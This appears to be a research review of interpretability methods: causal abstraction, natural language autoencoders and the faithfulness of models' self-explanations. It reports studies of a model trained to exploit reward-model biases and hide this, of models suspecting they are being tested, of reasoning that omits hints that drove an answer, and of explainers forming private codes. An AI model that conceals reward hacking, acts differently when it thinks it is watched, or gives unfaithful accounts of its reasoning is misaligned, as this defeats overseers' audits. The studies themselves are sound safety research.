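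Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which two neurons store "first". One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. Their activations are equal only if the inputs match. Networks that learn from data rarely store variables in such clearly separate neurons. In one trained on this puzzle, researchers could not match the variables to separate sets of neurons. They could match them to separate sets of coordinates after a rotation, which mixes the neurons' activations into new coordinates. For example, the sum of two activations might store "first" even if neither activation does alone.

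Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each one. In the example network in their appendix, four formulas had 100% accuracy, with 12 different arrangements of neurons in total. Two of these formulas seem to be the same explanation in different words. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and the other is "it is not the case that both or neither are 1", which uses the same neurons with on and off reversed.

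Other differences matter more. Either of two neurons could be the one that tracks whether at least one input is 1, and someone editing the network would need to know which. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks of different sizes on simple logic gates. Larger networks had far more explanations:

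| Neurons per layer | Median explanations, circuit first | Median explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm-first search. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so their parts may be less ambiguous than these counts suggest. But in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

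### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a fairly limited way of matching variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test perfectly on any network, given five assumptions:

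- The possible inputs are countable, as all possible texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network itself solves the task.

If every input produces unique activations, a complex enough mapping can identify which inputs a swap has combined. It can then compute the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the mapping itself is carrying out the algorithm, we can't learn anything about how the network normally works from a perfect score.

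Sutter and colleagues tested this on a network trained on a numerical version of the matching puzzle. With rotations, the algorithm above fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which would normally suggest that the network had finished using those variables by then. With a flexible mapping, itself a neural network, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The flexible mapping even reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

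They also tested language models from the Pythia family on naming a recipient, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Changing this variable should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

With a flexible mapping, this algorithm fitted untrained models of every size almost perfectly. It also fitted, less accurately, the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

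In practice, training does not always find a mapping that works. Another algorithm for the matching puzzle first copies one of the inputs and then computes the answer in a single step. It scored only about 50% even with the flexible mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect their mapping was too small, since the network seemed to retain the necessary information.

### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which include rotations. Geiger and colleagues point out that later layers can easily read information stored linearly, and that researchers have found many variables stored this way. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. But some small networks store sequences non-linearly, so a researcher who allows only linear mappings could miss a real mechanism.

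The Pythia experiments give this reply some support. As the largest model learned the recipient task, the accuracy of the linear mapping rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they have no formal argument for preferring the linear result.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear mappings can also mislead. It used an invented rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. Suppose one number in the activation, g, records gender, with −1 for the man and +1 for the woman, but has no effect on the verb. Another number, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each.

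A linear mapping can describe the same activation with the coordinates g and n − 2g. For the man, these are −1 and 1. If we replace his value of g with the woman's, +1, and leave the other coordinate at 1, translating back gives n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb only because of the mapping. Sutter and colleagues found such a mapping for a real model, Pythia-1B, and called the result a parasite feature.

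The same thing can happen with a plausible rule. Someone adding 27 and 64 by hand carries a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. A language model might have a variable that records the carry. If so, swapping in its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found something that passed the swap test.

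But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two coordinates involved, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. The supposed variable could control the answer, but removing it barely affected accuracy. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use the variable, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues also proved that rotations can produce parasite features, although under stricter conditions.

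### Simplicity, new inputs and several explanations

Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. In the XOR circuit, that means choosing "R copies P" over "R computes P or Q", which seems harmless. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. A trained network also may not use the simplest method. Researchers could prefer simpler mappings too, but they have no agreed way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

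Testing on new inputs is more useful. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned about particular names, although the algorithm should work for any name. The same test would have shown that the high scores on untrained language models were misleading.

Testing on new inputs can't solve every case, though. The parasite features worked on sentences and sums held out of training. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is nothing new to test apart from small amounts of noise. A different kind of intervention can still help, as removing the coordinates did for addition.

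Some researchers would accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to predict a network's output, it may not matter that there are others. Méloux and colleagues also discuss requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different tests.

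### What the evidence can support

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should use causal inference, the theory of when data can answer causal questions, to decide how much to claim. In their view, researchers cannot avoid the problem by accepting any explanation that proves useful. A researcher who tests an explanation on a convenient task usually hopes it will also work on a more important one. That hope is justified only if the test rules out explanations that would succeed on the first task but fail on the second.

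They recommend that researchers specify the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. The evidence supports whatever those explanations have in common. For the XOR circuit, a researcher who had settled on the lower cut-off could say that R is off only when both inputs are 1, because both formulas imply it, but could not say that R computes "P or Q".

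Some of their other examples concern common methods in interpretability:

| Finding | What it supports | What it does not show | Useful further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a circuit changes the output | The circuit can affect the output on the tested prompts | That this is the only circuit, or that the model needs it | Remove the circuit and look for alternatives |
| Adding a set of numbers to an activation makes the model more polite | Those numbers give some control over politeness | That the model has an internal variable for politeness | See whether the effect carries over to new settings and leaves other behaviour alone |

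How precise an explanation has to be depends on its use. A researcher who wants to steer a model's behaviour may only need to find a group of coordinates that together store several related concepts. But to edit one piece of knowledge without disturbing others, the researcher must also separate the concepts stored in that group.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could imply more than the method had established. The figure falls to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention.

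These figures measure how readers could interpret the wording, not how many findings are wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial grading, with some human checks, and ignored hedges such as "may". When seven language models repeated the grading, they agreed only moderately about which claims were too strong.

Some methods can guarantee a unique explanation, which better wording cannot do, but only under assumptions about the data. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of examples in which some concepts have changed. If the examples vary enough, it provably recovers those concepts. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, it cannot separate them, just as nobody could separate the barometer from the air pressure by watching the weather. The theory identifies the assumption, but researchers still have to check it for each model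 and dataset. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their framework can predict failures.

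## Translating a model's activations into text

Explaining a network one component at a time is slow, and someone still has to work out what the components do together. A more direct approach is to have another language model translate the activation at a single token into English. People with no training in interpretability can read the translation, but it can be wrong even when it is fluent.

### Asking questions about an activation

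An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that plays Taboo, a game in which the player hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identifies the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations.

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they know. For example, they might tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics, give the oracle an activation from later in the conversation, and ask it what the model is going to discuss. So the training covers only things researchers can find out in some other way.

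The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian could say yes because that is a plausible guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

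### A round trip through English

The main subject of that paper is a method from Anthropic that needs no questions or known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

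loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The error is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The reconstructor learns to predict h from the text. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, and training reinforces the descriptions that lead to the best reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

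FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Plain copies of the model were a poor starting point, because the verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training the two parts together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

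The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser could copy the passage the model was processing, or write in a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In early experiments without the initial training, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The final method also penalises the verbaliser for departing too far from its initial way of writing.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "cat" for activations that represent a dog and "dog" for activations that represent a cat, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The score would be the same, but the text would always give readers the wrong animal.

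Researchers can also test for such codes in other ways. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on their ordinary meaning. Denamganaï tried reconstructors that had not been trained with the verbaliser and found signs of a private code in the NLA for the open-weight model Gemma, but not in the one for Qwen.

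### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a rhyming couplet to test one of the NLA's explanations by intervention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggests that the model had planned its rhyme.

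To check, they edited the plan:

1. In the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor to get two activations.
3. They subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one, which left a set of numbers representing the edit.
4. They scaled these numbers to a chosen strength, added them to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model write the second line.

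The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit" altogether, but some of the new lines were incoherent. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

This intervention provides evidence that the edited part of the activation affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because adding something that represents "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had planned.

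A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus's instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and applied the difference as before, and Opus gave odd numbers more often. An edit that only encouraged Opus to repeat one of its words would not have had this effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the experiment apparently could not be repeated on the public version of Opus.

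### A Russian answer to an English question

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each involving a different language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well in advance and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be checking for clues to the user's "real" native language, so the researchers suspected that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

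This is probably the best demonstration of what NLAs are useful for. The explanations suggested a cause that the researchers might not have thought to ask about, and that they could then look for without the NLA. Finding the faulty data is strong circumstantial evidence that it caused the switching. A direct test would be to retrain the model with the data repaired and see whether the switching stops.

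### Searching for a hidden motive

The researchers also tested NLAs on a model whose misbehaviour had a known cause, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Its trainers had first shown it documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

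An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and had to discover that it knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to display one of its habits and found explanations describing the habit as a known reward-model bias.

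The improvement is large, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered. The NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on this model had found signs of the motive. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use.

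The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the invented study. It might have mentioned reward models because of this knowledge rather than what was in the activation. That may not matter to an auditor, since the finding was still correct, but it does affect whether the explanations are faithful. Researchers could check by giving activations from a normal version of Haiku to the NLA.

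*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on four ordinary models to 12 altered versions of those models, which hinted at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The NLAs had not been given the secret word, yet it appeared in their explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. The information must therefore have come from the activations, though a verbaliser could sometimes have inferred the word from hints in the text.

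### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many confabulations, which are false or unsupported claims. For example, the explanation of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge model to split explanations into separate claims and compare them with the text that produced the activations. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named entities such as people and 24% for other details. For example, an NLA might correctly identify a passage's subject as a Korean dynasty but name a king the passage doesn't mention.

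Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. This makes sense because nearby activations contain much of the same information, while a guess may differ each time. But a systematic mistake by the verbaliser would recur too.

The researchers tested whether the reconstructor could be used to catch false claims, on the assumption that false claims would not help it rebuild the activation. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction got worse. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to check individual claims. False claims related to the text were also more useful to the reconstructor than unrelated ones, since the name of the wrong king, for example, still identifies the dynasty the passage is about.

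All these tests concern the text the model read, which anyone can look up. People most want to check claims about what the model was planning or believed, and those could be more or less accurate than claims about the text.

### Picking out a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that even a perfect reconstruction would not support such claims. Its example is an explanation which states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the mention of these words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one, would have little effect on the score.

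Šekrst and Geld point out that the claim about softening would get credit if it brought the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the claim was true. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him but may be wrong about what he did.

They accept that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the model's behaviour, but they think the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it suggests testing explanations with interventions, which the reconstructor makes easy to run. They propose that NLA reports separate the part that identifies an activation from any claim about what the activation does, and that readers treat those claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

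This is hardest for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In one coding test, Anthropic's NLA found signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never expressed it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot observe what the model believes, so they changed things that should affect its beliefs. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it about the same, and adding activations associated with being tested raised it.

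Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation recording only that a prompt looks artificial would produce the same result. Some of the examples support their point. In one, an explanation that a task matched the SWE-bench format counted as a sign of suspicion, but a model can recognise a format without concluding that someone is testing it. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it detected less than the model had expressed in writing.

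Even claims about the text are often too imprecise to be useful. Denamganaï took 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, wrote a true summary of each, and created false versions by changing one or two facts, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A model judge then used the NLA's explanation to pick the true summary. The score is 0% if the explanation helps no more than one from another conversation, and 100% if the judge is always right.

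For Qwen, judges scored between 58% and 74% at identifying which conversation an explanation came from. But when the model judge used the explanations to tell true summaries from similar false ones, it scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself, and 19% when it read an activation oracle's answers. Denamganaï asked the oracle only one general question, though, and oracles are better suited to specific ones.

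### Better reconstruction and worse claims

Zhang and Turner used Qwen2.5-7B to test whether an NLA needs true explanations to reconstruct activations well. They had Claude write false statements about each text for the initial training, then trained the NLA's two parts together as usual. If good reconstructions required true explanations, the NLA should either learn to produce true ones or reconstruct badly.

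| Initial training | Final FVE | True claims before joint training | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained on false statements rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal NLA, even though more than 99% of its claims were false. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make things up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score may therefore come from a small part of the explanation.

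Joint training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another version, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of training, probably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. The training seems to remove useless statements, which are not necessarily the false ones.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated Anthropic's training method on three open-weight models. An index of confabulation rose with the FVE in all three (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models, and found that the text did not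 support, or contradicted, more than 75% of the NLAs' claims.

The index gives equal weight to unsupported claims and to writing faults such as repetition, each measured relative to its starting level. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, while the number of writing faults roughly doubled, so much of the rise in the index reflects worse writing. The correlations also do not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the FVE.

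Meanwhile, the explanations became more informative. For pairs of sentences like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", they became better at indicating who lent the book to whom.

Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on the reward, which can fail to reflect useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but the reconstructor still has to make a single guess. If it guesses east, its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Its average error would also be 2 without the explanation, so the verbaliser gets no credit.

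Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the explanation. If the blurred copy appears to point north-east, "east or west" rules out north and leaves east as the best answer. The explanation now improves the reconstruction, so the verbaliser gets credit for it. These were the results:

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text correct, standard NLA | Questions about the text correct, Flow-NLA |
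|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's writing also had fewer faults. The method is an improvement, but most of its claims are still unsupported, and the new reward still does not require them to be true.

### Changing one claim at a time

A high score for a whole explanation reveals little about any single claim in it, so in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. If the reconstruction got noticeably worse, the claim counted as grounded, meaning the reconstruction depended on it.

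In Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. They scored almost as well after paraphrasing but badly when Dingeto hid the main content words, so the score seems to depend much more on the general subject than on the details.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, and if the claim test is equally insensitive, the true figure would be about 7%. The other claims were not necessarily false, since the verbaliser can state something true that the reconstructor ignores. Still, many of the details may not have been in the activation at all. Dingeto's linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read information from an activation, recovered specific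 facts about three times less accurately than the general subject.

A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the NLAs developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true claims but mostly could not use the false wording. This shows that private codes can arise in small NLAs, but not how common they are in larger NLAs.

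Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During training, extra components make the model keep chosen information in a form that a linear probe can read. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then described this information correctly almost every time. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that appeared in the text rose from 6% to about 45%.

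The probe was a better check than the reconstruction score. Dingeto simulated a liar who changed a true word in an explanation to a false one, choosing the change that least affected the score. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lying. Given one true claim and one false one, a probe on the RECAP model still ranked the true one higher 95% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary model. But the probe can check only information that someone chose in advance. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information it stores, and changing the activation hardly affected Pythia's behaviour.

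### Training for longer

The critics mostly studied whether an explanation's claims are accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests closer to what an auditor needs, using Qwen3-8B. Mossing also co-wrote Anthropic's original paper.

In one group of tests, models answered questions about an author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The NLA apparently extracted information from the activations that Qwen could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to such a model may need an NLA less for these questions.

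Bazzani and Mossing then made three changes to the method. They let the verbaliser read 28 layers instead of one, added a summary of the activations at earlier tokens, and finished with 50 rounds of training in which a model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The resulting NLA did better on most of the tests and made substantially fewer false claims.

Rewarding accuracy from the start worked less well because the explanations became vague. One text was about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout placed it in a "likely university setting". The vaguer explanation contains fewer mistakes but gives readers less to check.

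They also tracked the scores, averaged over 12 runs, through 500 rounds of joint training. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at identifying a book's period and at describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

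Copying the text is one way to help the reconstructor. In a version that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens, the explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of Anthropic's original NLAs, although for a different model.

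Scores on the test most relevant to causal explanation did not improve after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes to the method helped much. In this test, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions but a wrong answer in the last question. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the NLA's explanation had to indicate whether the square was the reason. The researchers could check the explanation because they had also run that question without the misleading square.

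Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's results suggest that the NLA may instead leave out information about the cause that the activations do contain. In a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, a linear probe could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint.

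## Models explaining their own decisions

The simplest way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. This requires no access to the model's files, and the reply comes in ordinary prose. But like a chain of thought, the reply may not match the process that produced the answer.

### Reasons that leave out a planted bias

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, then asked a new question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models often chose that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern. Because the researchers had arranged the options themselves, they could tell that the order had influenced the models.

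Later tests planted hints in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has left out a cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Reasoning may be more faithful on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, though models can keep writing long after they have settled on one.

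These tests work only if the hint changes the model's answers. Suppose a hint changes 300 of an older model's 1,000 answers but only 10 of a newer model's. The newer model is right not to mention the hint on the other 990 questions, because the hint didn't influence those answers. If it mentions the hint in 5 of the 10 answers that changed, its true rate of acknowledgement could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning.

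Hints still change some models' answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that one set of hints changed the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b's answers on 35% of exam-style questions. But these tests don't examine ordinary answers, so a model that resisted every hint could still misreport its reasons for those.

### Predicting the next answer

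Mayne and colleagues test explanations of ordinary answers by measuring their simulatability, in four steps:

1. A model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, then gives an answer and an explanation.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the answer and a slightly changed case. It guesses how the first model will answer the changed case.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
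4. The first model answers the changed case, which shows whether each guess was right.

For example, a model might predict heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. An explanation of the first answer that mentioned age would have helped the predictor guess the second.

Most of the changed cases are real records that differ from the original in one or two features. Mayne and colleagues prefer these to invented edits, which can describe people who could not exist. One earlier method generated a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

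They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of these consist of tables turned into sentences, with questions such as whether an employee will leave or a cancer will return. The seventh presents dilemmas for a self-driving car. The score, averaged over five predictors, is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

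For the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 65.73% to 69.51%. That is a gain of 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27, so the NSG is 11%. A score of 100% would mean the explanations removed every error, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Every predictor wrong |
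|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

All 18 models had positive overall scores, from 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but size and strength made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Average scores by subject ranged from 6% on the car dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations did more harm than good on the dilemmas, where it scored −30%.

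No real model could reach 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. A predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would score 77.8%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

### What the predictors gain

Some of the improvement has little to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, predictors too often predicted that changing a case would change the model's answer. As a predictor, Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same without explanations, and in 20.4% with them. Its overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If the answer stayed the same in about 65% of all cases, the reduction in this mistake would account for the entire gain. Scoring a simple rule that always predicts "no change" would help show how much the explanations add beyond this.

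Stronger predictors also benefited less. The NSG, calculated from the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report, is 33% to 36% for the three open-weight predictors but 23% to 24% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The same explanation can therefore get quite different scores depending on which model uses it to make predictions.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) found an even larger difference. Models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a judge model predicted their answers to variations on those questions. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, and without explanations, the weaker one scored 40.5% on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so some of its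 gain probably came from being more willing to guess.

The gains also depended on how the question was varied. The weaker judge often improved most when a key word was replaced, as in "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?". The stronger judge improved more consistently when a quantity changed, such as from "all birds" to "some birds". When background facts were added to the question, explanations helped the stronger judge little because it could already predict many of the answers. The 28 people in the same study improved by only two points, although they became much more confident.

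An explanation can be informative and still produce only a small gain, because a model acting as predictor may not use it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, including one that classified biographies by occupation. One explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against someone being a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with either explanation, although the first seems far more useful. The predictors apparently inferred the occupation without using the explanation and gave it as the classifier's output.

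Hiding the occupation names did not solve the problem, because the explanations that scored best then merely revealed which name belonged to which hidden label and did not describe how the classifier worked.

### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model.

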